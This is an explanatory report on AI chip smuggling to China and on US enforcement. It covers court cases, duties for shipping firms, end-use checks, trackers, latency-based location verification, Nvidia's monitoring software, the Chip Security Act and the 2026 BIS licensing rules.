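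Two years after ruling against FedEx, the D.C. Circuit (2024) set aside a $1 million fine on Amazon, whose warehousing and delivery service foreign sellers had used for unlawful imports of plant and animal products. It held that civil liability for aiding and abetting generally requires "conscious and culpable participation", and that providing a neutral service isn't enough. Unlike FedEx, Amazon could use ordinary judicial review, and the statutes in its case lacked the long history of strict liability that Congress preserved for export controls. A carrier could cite the Amazon ruling against BIS, but it would still have to overcome the FedEx decision.

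### Relabelled chips in New Jersey

FedEx's argument about contents applies much better to Operation Gatekeeper, where the smugglers allegedly hid what the goods were, than to FedEx's own fines. O'Neill's sworn complaint against Fanyue Gong, a Chinese citizen who owned a technology company in Brooklyn, describes shipping firms' role in the case.

In March 2025 a Houston company, which O'Neill doesn't name, arranged to collect processors from a US supplier's distribution centre. They reached a US logistics company's warehouse in New York the next day. A logistics company in China had asked the US company to receive such goods, store and palletise them, and truck them to another warehouse in New York, leased by a separate shipping company. The US logistics company later moved this work to a warehouse in New Jersey.

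The orders from China gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but not their contents, which such paperwork normally lists. Whenever a shipment arrived, the Chinese company sent people it called engineers to "test and inspect" it. According to O'Neill, Gong hired them, and their real job was to replace Nvidia's labels with those of SANDKYAN, a company that investigators believe doesn't exist. One engineer told agents that he had done this four or five times and that Gong had never told him why. The export papers then described the goods as adapters or controllers.

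The US logistics company therefore knew some things that the export filing concealed. Its representative had seen boxes marked "Nvidia" at least once and had taken photographs. It also knew that a Chinese customer gave the instructions, didn't say what the boxes contained, sent strangers to open them and had every load taken to the same place. But it handled only the domestic part of the journey, so it may not have known that the chips were going abroad. O'Neill doesn't accuse it of anything. The shipping company that received the pallets next had less chance of noticing, because the goods allegedly carried the new labels by then.

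Agents were already investigating the network when they interviewed the representative on 10 May 2025. They learned that 14 pallets bound for the New York shipping company were in the New Jersey warehouse and that 26 more were on the way. Two days later agents, one of them undercover, went to the warehouse and watched people replacing the labels. The government then took custody of the processors. It's unclear from the complaint whether the logistics company came forward or the agents approached it. Either way, the agents learned from its records and photographs where to look and what to look for.

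O'Neill alleges that employees of a Hong Kong logistics company took part in the conspiracy, and that the company sent at least $1.5 million to the Houston buyer. If that is true, the company's duty to ask questions was useless, because the employees who should have asked them already knew the answers.

Alan Hao Hsu of the Houston area and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 processors, and that he and Hao Global received more than $50 million from China. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that Hsu paid his supplier $53 million, and that prosecutors estimate only about $50 million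 worth of the processors reached China. CyberScoop describes the whole $160 million as sales to Chinese businesses, which fits poorly with both the supplier payment and the prosecutors' estimate.

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. The maximum is a poor guide to what courts impose. In June 2026, a Chinese national was sentenced to one year and one day in a separate chip case in California (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

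The government also charged Gong and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. A complaint by another BIS agent, Tyler Fox (2025), accuses Yuan of conspiring to violate the export control statute. Prosecutors allege that Yuan helped find inspectors for the Hong Kong company and agreed to have the inspectors told not to mention China. After the government detained the processors, he allegedly joined discussions about what story would get them released. Both men pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

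A change in White House policy has helped their defence. On the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump said the US would let Nvidia sell H200s, one of the smuggled models, to approved Chinese customers. In June 2026 the Houston judge, Kenneth Hoyt, ordered prosecutors to hand over non-public White House documents about the policy change. Prosecutors objected that the documents were privileged, and Hoyt had indicated that he might dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). He withdrew the demand on 15 June in an order that also delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The new policy doesn't legalise the earlier shipments, because a seller still needs a licence, but it may make it harder to convince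 a jury that the chips were so dangerous.

### A property company that bought processors

The Florida case involved a different lie, about the buyer's business. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen sent chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025. Ho and Li controlled the buyer, Janford Realtor of Tampa, which never took part in a property deal despite its name. Raymond allegedly supplied the chips through his electronics company in Alabama.

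The group sent 400 of Nvidia's A100 processors to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100, which came before the H100, has a TPP of 4,992, just above the US threshold of 4,800, because it performs about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The group also planned to send ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and 50 H200 processors, but law enforcement stopped both shipments. Prosecutors say more than $3.89 million came from China to fund the scheme.

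The published account gives no indication that a carrier or forwarder discovered the scheme, and it contains no accusation that one helped. There is also no explanation of how investigators learned of the first two exports or intercepted the others. Three federal agencies, including BIS, worked on the case.

A forwarder could have followed every rule and still moved the 400 processors. The alleged lies were about the users and the destination, and at the time nobody needed a licence to send such chips to an ordinary company in Malaysia or Thailand. If the papers listed a plausible Malaysian buyer, the lack of a licence would not have looked suspicious. A forwarder that saw Janford's name on the papers and knew what it was shipping would have had reason to ask why a property company was exporting data-centre processors. But a convincing contract might have satisfied the forwarder, and prosecutors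 say the group had fake ones ready.

The Justice Department charged all four with violating the export control statute, conspiring to violate it, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. Ho and Raymond are also charged with money laundering. Each export violation carries up to 20 years in prison. The charges had not been tested in court when the department announced them. A December 2026 EconoTimes article on five US chip cases, including this one, reports guilty pleas, judgments and a decision excluding key evidence. The only defendant it names as pleading guilty is Willy Sun, in the Super Micro case, and it doesn't say which cases involved the judgments or the excluded evidence.

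Other accused smugglers allegedly used the same kind of lie on a larger scale. In October 2026 the government arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company. According to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, it alleges that he and others used false paperwork and routes through Malaysia and Singapore to send servers worth more than $300 million to China in 2023 and 2024. A forwarder now has a better chance of catching this, because most shipments of controlled chips to Malaysia and Singapore have needed a licence since November 2026. The forwarder can ask for the licence number or the reason that none is needed, but it will only think to ask if the papers show that the goods are controlled.

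### The case for asking more of carriers

Shipping firms are physically close to the goods, and the largest ones have records from many countries. The Gatekeeper warehouse had better information than any official at the time. FedEx's software problem shows that some failures are cheap to fix. These are good arguments for requiring more of shipping firms, but they apply much more strongly to some firms and checks than to others.

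Shipping companies cannot open every parcel. At ten minutes each, checking FedEx's 15 million daily packages would take 2.5 million hours of work a day, or more than 300,000 eight-hour shifts. If screening software picked out one parcel in a thousand for a person to check, the work would fall to about 300 shifts, which FedEx could afford. But inspectors would still need to recognise relabelled processors, and nearly all of the 15,000 parcels they delayed each day would be legitimate.

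Delays hurt a business that sells speed, and a carrier worried about fines will refuse some lawful shipments too. In June 2019 FedEx returned a Huawei phone that a journalist had tried to send from Britain to the United States. US rules didn't forbid the shipment, and FedEx apologised. China was investigating FedEx at the time for misdirecting Huawei's parcels. A carrier that operates in both the United States and China can get into trouble for stopping too many shipments as well as too few.

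A narrower duty would suit freight better. Regulators could require forwarders and warehouses that handle commercial electronics to obtain a written description of the goods and the name of the final recipient before accepting a pallet. That would add a few minutes to an order and little to the cost of moving a $200,000 server. The Gatekeeper customer would probably have supplied a false description, as its associates allegedly did in the export filings. But the warehouse would have had a document describing the goods as "adapters" and a photograph of boxes marked "Nvidia", a mismatch much harder to overlook than a missing description.

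Small forwarders don't need a lawyer to ask what is in a box, record the answer and refuse to handle unexplained relabelling. If the duty also included judging a chip's export classification, which even sellers get wrong, they could fairly object that large competitors can spread the cost of compliance staff over many more shipments.

Strict liability alone is a poor way to get firms to check shipments, because a carrier is liable whether or not it checks, and checking may give it the knowledge that turns a civil matter into a criminal one. BIS tries to correct this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge and by treating firms with good compliance programmes more leniently. Companies would have a stronger reason to report suspicious shipments if BIS clearly promised not to fine those that did so before delivery. The promise would have to exclude firms that knowingly took part in the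 scheme, such as the Hong Kong company in O'Neill's complaint.

Making better use of existing records may matter more than collecting new ones. Avellar and Grunewald, who expect little from document checks alone, propose comparing a sample of shipments across several companies' records, including licences, air waybills, carrier tracking data and warehouse receipts. BIS already has the authority to do this, though they say it is unclear how systematically it does. Software could do much of the comparison. A smuggler who gives each firm false papers would have to keep them all consistent with the seller's own record of what left the distribution centre. In the Gatekeeper case, the seller knew it had released Nvidia processors, but the export filings mentioned adapters, and nobody had to compare the two.

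Even a perfect comparison of records can't show where goods go after the last recorded delivery. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 allegedly received the servers as the declared buyer and then had them repacked in unmarked boxes, so the delivery record would have looked correct. Investigators have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments to follow goods after delivery.

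## Inspections, trackers and electronic location checks

Checking whether a server is still in place a month after delivery requires visiting it, following a tracker hidden inside it, or sending its chips a signal and timing the response. The last method, an electronic location check, is the newest, and in December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that could require it.

### Who makes the visit, and who has to agree

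BIS may visit a foreign buyer before deciding on a licence, to see whether the buyer is what it claims to be, or after delivery, to see whether the goods arrived and are still there. BIS export control officers based at US embassies and consulates make many of these visits. BIS also sends agents from the United States on short trips, and where it has no officer it may ask a trade official at the embassy to go.

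The visitor asks to see the goods, compares serial numbers with the shipping papers and asks how the company uses the equipment. Both the company and the host government have to agree to the visit. Under a 2004 understanding with China, BIS asks the country's commerce ministry to arrange each visit there, and a ministry official comes along. The ministry can therefore block a check by not scheduling it.

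Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a government prevents it from checking a company for 60 days, it can start putting that company on its Unverified List. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions for shipments to companies on the list. If the check is still blocked after another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List. In December 2022 BIS took 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List because it had been able to check them.

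Singapore and Malaysia have been more accommodating, and officials have visited Megaspeed's sites in both countries. But officials can check only what is in the building on the day they visit.

Suppliers also make inspection visits, and they can punish a refusal faster than a government can. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Huang had defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed by saying Nvidia had "counted every one" of its processors there. Both statements could be true if the inspections happened at different times, but a count is less reliable if the customer chose which visits to allow.

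### Officers and money

BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks in 2023, a record at the time. The checks covered all the goods BIS controls, including machine tools and aircraft parts. TechInsights estimates that Nvidia shipped about 3.8 million data-centre processors that year. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

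The comparison is a little misleading, because a large buyer keeps thousands of chips in one building. The 2,107 servers that Super Micro's staff recorded at Company-1 would hold nearly 17,000 chips. One officer could eventually visit every large data centre in a region, but couldn't return often enough to notice that a warehouse had emptied between visits, or follow up on dozens of small buyers who each received a few pallets.

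In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, up from $235 million for 2026. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* says the money would pay for 1,077 positions, including nearly 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more export control officers abroad. The 40 officers are the part of the request that matters most for end-use checks.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. According to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, he said the funding request would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. The earlier article puts the enforcement share at about $255 million, so the two figures probably cover different activities. BIS has also supported extending the time limit for bringing a case from five years to ten,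 which would help with a backlog but would not help find servers sooner.

By mid-November Congress had not settled BIS's 2027 funding. The House Appropriations Committee had passed its Commerce Department bill by 32 votes to 28, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026), which forecast stopgap funding well into the autumn. Stopgap laws normally keep agencies near the previous year's level. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for BIS, $35.8 million less than the request but 76% more than in 2026. The bill's text (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) is a draft dated 12 November that the committee had not yet voted on.

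BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and Kessler said the 2026 total was already double that of 2025. The penalties go to the Treasury, so they don't pay for more officers in Singapore.

### Trackers in the packaging

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. The trackers reportedly went only into selected shipments under investigation, to detect diversion to China and gather evidence against the people behind it. Two of the sources described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. Customs officers had used the method by 1985, when they hid a tracker in a shipment of equipment from Hughes Aircraft, according to Reuters.

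Export enforcement agents may be able to install a tracker with administrative approval, but a court order makes the evidence easier to use in a criminal trial. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), agents hid a radio beeper in a can of ether that drug suspects were buying. The US Supreme Court held that handing over the can was lawful because its owner had agreed to the beeper, but that the agents needed a warrant to follow the beeper inside private homes. By that reasoning, agents have a strong legal position when a server maker lets them hide a tracker before the sale, and a weaker one when they use it without a warrant to learn what is inside a private building.

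A federal judge can authorise agents to follow a tracker outside the judge's district if they install it within the district. The order doesn't entitle them to enter a warehouse in Johor, so they would still need Malaysia's help there. If a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia, US agents have no opportunity to open the box unless the manufacturer or the Taiwanese authorities cooperate.

Smugglers also know about trackers. Resellers in China told Reuters that they searched diverted servers for them, and court papers in the ALX Solutions case include a message telling an alleged conspirator to look for one. A smuggler could defeat a tracker in the packaging by throwing away the box, or mislead investigators by leaving the tracker in the declared warehouse, where it would keep sending the declared location until its battery died. Trackers therefore suit investigations that already have a suspect,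 but they would work poorly as a routine check on every buyer.

### Documents, visits, cameras and returns

Avellar and Grunewald compare methods of checking chips' locations that BIS or private firms could introduce within about a year. They rate each method against three kinds of violator: well-funded buyers linked to a state, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers set up purely to divert chips. A "high" rating means all three would find the method hard to evade, while a "low" rating means a moderately resourced violator could defeat it alone. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement rather than tests.

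| Method | What happens | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | An auditor follows a sample of chips through invoices, waybills and warehouse records | Low | Not invasive |
| Site visit | An inspector sees the chips and checks serial numbers | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | An inspector watches the server room remotely | Medium | Relatively invasive, for the installation only |
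| Guided video walkthrough | Staff carry a camera and follow an inspector's instructions | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return | The owner must send in a chip that BIS picks by serial number | High | Relatively invasive |
| Response delay | A trusted server times the chip's reply to a signal | High | Not invasive |

Document tracing rates low because smugglers can forge papers, but good records make site visits more effective. To confirm that the right chips are present, an inspector needs a list of the ones that should be there. US export filings show what a buyer has received over time, but the EAR's general record-keeping rules don't require the buyer to log what remains on site. BIS does require such logs, with a report every six months, from data centres in a special programme for pre-approved foreign operators.

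Site visits are rated highly because an inspector can physically examine the machines. But the alleged use of dummies to deceive a Commerce Department officer in the Super Micro case shows that this isn't enough by itself. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the ID of everyone who meets them against a list sent in advance, examine the labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. The surest test is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity with the secret key the manufacturer built into it, which, unlike a serial number, a smuggler can't print.

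Electricity use could be a cheaper clue. Ansari notes that data centres already meter their power, and that this gives a rough measure of computing activity. Thousands of dummy servers would use almost no power, but neither would real servers still in storage.

Inspecting by video saves travel but makes it easier to stage a scene, and software can now generate false footage in real time. The researchers want each fixed camera to carry a digital certificate proving which device the pictures come from, and to be in view of another camera. In a video walkthrough, the inspector can ask for something unpredictable, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. The researchers also warn against checking only what a company declares. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, concentrated on declared sites and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

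With random returns, chips would go to the inspectors. BIS would pick chips at random from a register of owners and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send them by an established courier to a US embassy or trade office. An owner whose chips were in Shenzhen would struggle to get the selected ones back in time.

The strength of the method depends on the number of requests. Suppose a company declares 2,000 chips and has secretly sent 200 of them to China. Each request then has a 90% chance of picking a chip that is still there, so the chance that 30 requests all miss the diverted ones is

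0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04.

BIS would discover the diversion 96% of the time. If half of the chips had been diverted, BIS would discover it slightly more often with five requests. If all had been diverted, as prosecutors allege happened to 66 servers in the Keelung case by the end of February 2026, a single request would be enough.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would be a small burden, because data centres already replace failed chips. They cite a study of 1,056 processors in which about 0.45% a year needed replacing, which would be nine a year in a fleet of 2,000. But the 30 returns in the example above would be more than three times as many. Removing a chip would also require shutting down its server, leaving the other seven chips idle. The argument works better for a light programme aimed at companies that have sent most of their chips away. BIS could lend spare chips to reduce the disruption,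 and Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few risky places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Embassy staff would still need secure storage and enough training to recognise a swapped serial number.

### What a fast reply proves

The delay method works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known address, which Avellar and Grunewald call a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. Only that chip can produce the signature, and it can't do so before it receives the number.

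Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so the chip can't be farther from the server than

distance = 200 km/ms × reply time ÷ 2.

If the reply takes 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometres. It's usually much closer, because cables take indirect routes and both the network equipment and the chip itself add delay.

If the server is in Singapore, a reply within 8 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in China. Even the island of Hainan, in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to reply. Hollow fibre carries light up to 50% faster, so an 8-millisecond reply could come from up to 1,200 kilometres away, which is still well short of Hainan.

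The same reply only places the chip within 800 kilometres of Singapore, an area that includes all of peninsular Malaysia, the southern tip of Thailand and much of Sumatra. Timings from two or three servers would narrow the area to where their ranges overlap, but wouldn't distinguish a licensed data centre from the building next door. This precision is enough to enforce a rule against sending chips to China, but it wouldn't detect a sale from one Malaysian company to another.

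A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is. A chip in Johor on a congested network might take 40 milliseconds to reply, and so might one in Shanghai. An operator could also route traffic indirectly to hide where the chip is and blame the network for the delay.

A smuggler could make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia by exploiting a generous time limit. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore over ordinary fibre. If the rule accepted any reply under 30 milliseconds, to allow for poor connections in Malaysia, the chip could pass by using a private, nearly straight fibre line, but it would fail a 15-millisecond limit. More servers near the places that BIS worries about would allow tighter limits, so the researchers recommend building dense networks of them there. An attacker could also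 take over a landmark server and falsify its timings, or extract a chip's key and install a small computer in Johor to answer in the chip's place.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software for electronic location checks would cost less than $1 million to develop, and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Someone has already built a rough prototype for the H100.

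Electronic location checks require the chip to have power and a network connection. A boxed chip has neither, so the checks miss any diversion between the factory and the data centre, which is when most of the servers in the criminal cases allegedly disappeared. If a register of chips set a deadline for each chip's first response, a missed deadline would serve as a warning. The warning might come weeks after the servers had reached China, and their new owner could keep them off the public internet for good, but it would at least identify the buyer who had received them.

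### Nvidia's software

Nvidia has built a version of this check into Fleet Intelligence, its software for managing large numbers of processors. The customer installs a small open-source program on its servers, which sends data on temperature, power use and faults to an online service run by Nvidia. The service can also estimate a processor's location from network delays. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service can't switch a processor off and that operators could at first decline to use it.

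Nvidia has since made it harder to refuse. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol before they could become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

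That is less than 3% of TechInsights' estimate for 2023 alone. The software supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it can cryptographically confirm a processor's identity only in Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100 and H200, which feature in most of the smuggling cases, are Hopper chips, while the B300s in the Keelung case are Blackwell.

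It's unclear how Nvidia will enforce the new requirement. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain how an audit would verify location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia named no penalty for customers who don't comply. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

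The requirement might have exposed a buyer like Company-1 if Nvidia had classed it as a neocloud, because thousands of servers would never have appeared on the system. The requirement wouldn't have applied to Janford Realtor, the Florida property company. Huang told senators that chips reached China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". A condition that Nvidia imposes on its own customers has little effect on buyers that far down the chain.

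### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, a week after the Super Micro indictment became public.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main duty from that version. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require covered chips sent to or moved within a foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be electronic, like the delay method, or physical, like regular audits of the buyer's site. The department chooses which mechanisms count.

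The bill is much milder than the phrase "chip tracking" suggests. It doesn't force companies to add tracking hardware or a remote off-switch, and the department can accept security practices a company already has, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The department can also waive some requirements if they would harm US competitiveness. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that chipmakers must also pass on credible information about possible diversion.

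Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which needn't be random. A company that knows the date can borrow servers for the day. The objection is sound, but the Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations by requiring short notice and random samples. She also thinks the one-year deadline is too long, but it is an upper limit, and the department would need time to decide what evidence each kind of mechanism must produce.

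On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, agreed to include the bill in the annual defence act along with two other measures on chips. His was the last approval the negotiators needed, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both houses still had to pass the act, and the White House could seek changes. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, but individual measures can be dropped. In 2025 Nvidia's lobbying helped to remove a bill that would have given American buyers priority for AI chips.

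### Security holes, wary customers and Beijing

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's own staff in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia didn't comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

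The claim that tracking is infeasible was weak even before Foster spoke, because Nvidia was already selling chips with built-in keys and offering software that estimates location. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had described adding location checks to a chip's built-in software as a "tame" technical problem, with clear limits and a clear test of success. It classed enforcing export controls to track chips as a "wicked" problem, which has no final solution. The complaint that tracking is untested is fairer, since nobody has published a trial of the delay method against people trying to cheat it.

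Nvidia's security argument is better. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building backdoors and off-switches into chips would help hackers and hostile governments. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave its agencies built-in access. A researcher soon found a flaw in it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* also quotes Nvidia as saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

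The argument applies most strongly to an off-switch, because anyone who learned to trigger it could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers. Signing a random number gives nobody control over the chip, but smaller risks remain. Any extra software that listens to a network may contain a flaw, and a central list of where every AI processor is would attract spies. Making the code public and listing only the country each chip is in would reduce both risks.

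Some customers will still object. A company in Europe or the Gulf may not want an American supplier to know where its computing power is, or may suspect that a chip that can prove its location now will have an off-switch later. Nvidia responds that customers install and manage the software themselves and can read its code. That control reassures customers, but it also weakens enforcement because they can remove the software.

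Beijing has used such fears. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. They also wanted to build up domestic chipmakers, so it's hard to know how much the tracking proposals affected the decision. Nvidia now has less to lose in China. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, though it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

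Ansari argues that such hardware should be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a trace. Tamper-proof hardware, which would prevent interference altogether, is a much harder goal. A state laboratory might defeat a tamper-evident chip, but a broker with 50 servers to sell would have to do so on every server or explain why they had stopped responding.

### Private auditors

Most of these methods need more people than BIS has, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that it accredit private firms to do much of the work. Grunewald and Onni Aarne had set out the idea in March 2026 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. No such accreditation exists yet.

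An accredited auditor could trace documents, visit data centres, direct video walkthroughs, and review whether a seller had properly checked its customers. The auditor would report to BIS on a standard form. BIS software would compare the reports with licences and export filings to find large customers that a seller hadn't reported. BIS staff would review the risky cases. The auditors could include local firms that speak the language and can judge whether a lease or a company register is genuine.

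Private auditors would also avoid part of the consent problem, because the buyer would agree to visits in the sales contract and no diplomat would need to ask permission. A host government might still regard a firm that reports to BIS as an arm of the US government. China's data security law, for example, forbids companies to give data stored in the country to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. Malaysia and Singapore, where auditors would be more useful, have less reason to object if their own authorities receive copies of the reports.

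The main worry is whether the auditor is independent. If the seller or buyer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep that client happy. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro scheme relied on a "friendly" auditor. BIS could assign auditors, repeat a sample of their visits with its own officers and withdraw accreditation from firms that missed something obvious. A firm with many clients would then have more to lose from one false report than it could earn from the buyer who wanted it.

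The contract binds only the company that signed it. If that company sells the servers, the auditor has no right to enter the next owner's warehouse unless the sale contract includes the same obligation, and a smuggler has no reason to include it.

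## Two US rules of 2026 that change the route

In 2026 BIS changed the conditions for selling advanced chips abroad. In January it opened a narrow legal route to China for chips such as Nvidia's H200, provided they enter the United States first. In November it began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

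### A legal route to China for the H200

From 2022, BIS reviewed applications to send powerful AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expected to refuse them. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for some chips. To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which the processor exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave two examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed, so its TPP is about 15,800, and its bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X comes closer to both limits, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed them.

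The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't use this policy for a new model designed specially for China, as the H800 and H20 were. In the press release on the rule (BIS 2026), Jeffrey Kessler argued that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an exporter must certify that the Chinese order will not delay deliveries to US customers or take up foundry capacity that they need for similar or better chips. It must also certify that shipments of the model to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 900,000 H200s to US customers, it could send up to 450,000 to China, a third of the combined total.

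A distributor would struggle to certify these things, because only the manufacturer knows its total sales and what its foundry is making. Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration's New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026) expects only a handful of companies to be able to use the policy.

The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, keep the chips physically secure and prevent people on US restriction lists from using them over the internet. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must name the remote users in China and other countries of concern. Gibson Dunn points out that Chinese law may forbid the buyer from handing over these names. The main safeguard against military use therefore depends on information that the Chinese authorities can withhold.

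Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must also confirm that the chips perform as the application claims. The laboratory may test a sample that it picks from each batch, according to JD Supra. This should expose a seller who replaces a whole consignment with faster chips, though a sample might miss a few faster chips mixed in with the approved ones.

### Why the chips go through the United States

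The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence to send the same chips to China from Taiwan or any other foreign country. The law firm Pillsbury explains that chips made abroad must therefore enter the United States before they can go to China under a licence. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the legal route to China now runs across the Pacific to the United States and back.

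When the chips arrive in the US, the importer must file a customs entry giving their description, value and origin. US customs officers can open the boxes at the border without a warrant. After the laboratory test and before the chips leave, the exporter files the shipment details and the licence number. Officials can then compare the customs entry, the laboratory's confirmation and the export filing. A direct flight from Taiwan to China would create none of these US records. While the chips are on US soil, agents can get a search warrant for the warehouse, which they could not do in Malaysia.

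But customs officers see only the chips that a licensed exporter brings them, and a smuggler with servers in Taiwan or Thailand has no reason to send them through California. Once the aircraft leaves the US, BIS also has to depend on the Chinese buyer's promises and on visits that China's commerce ministry has to schedule.

The detour also lets the US government collect money. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China in return for 25% of the revenue. On 14 January 2026, he imposed a 25% tariff on imports of chips in the same performance range, under a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the chips as imports. Chips for US data centres, research, start-ups and some other domestic uses are exempt.

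Importers can't claim the tariff back when they export the chips, even inside a finished server. Gibson Dunn warns that this penalises companies that build servers in the United States for foreign customers. If an H200 is worth $30,000 at customs, the tariff on the eight in a server is $60,000, while a rival that assembles the same server in Taiwan for a German customer pays no US tariff. Server makers therefore have a reason to keep chips meant for third countries out of the United States. If they did, BIS would lose the export filing it gets when such a server leaves California, and the alleged smugglers took their servers from this kind of shipment.

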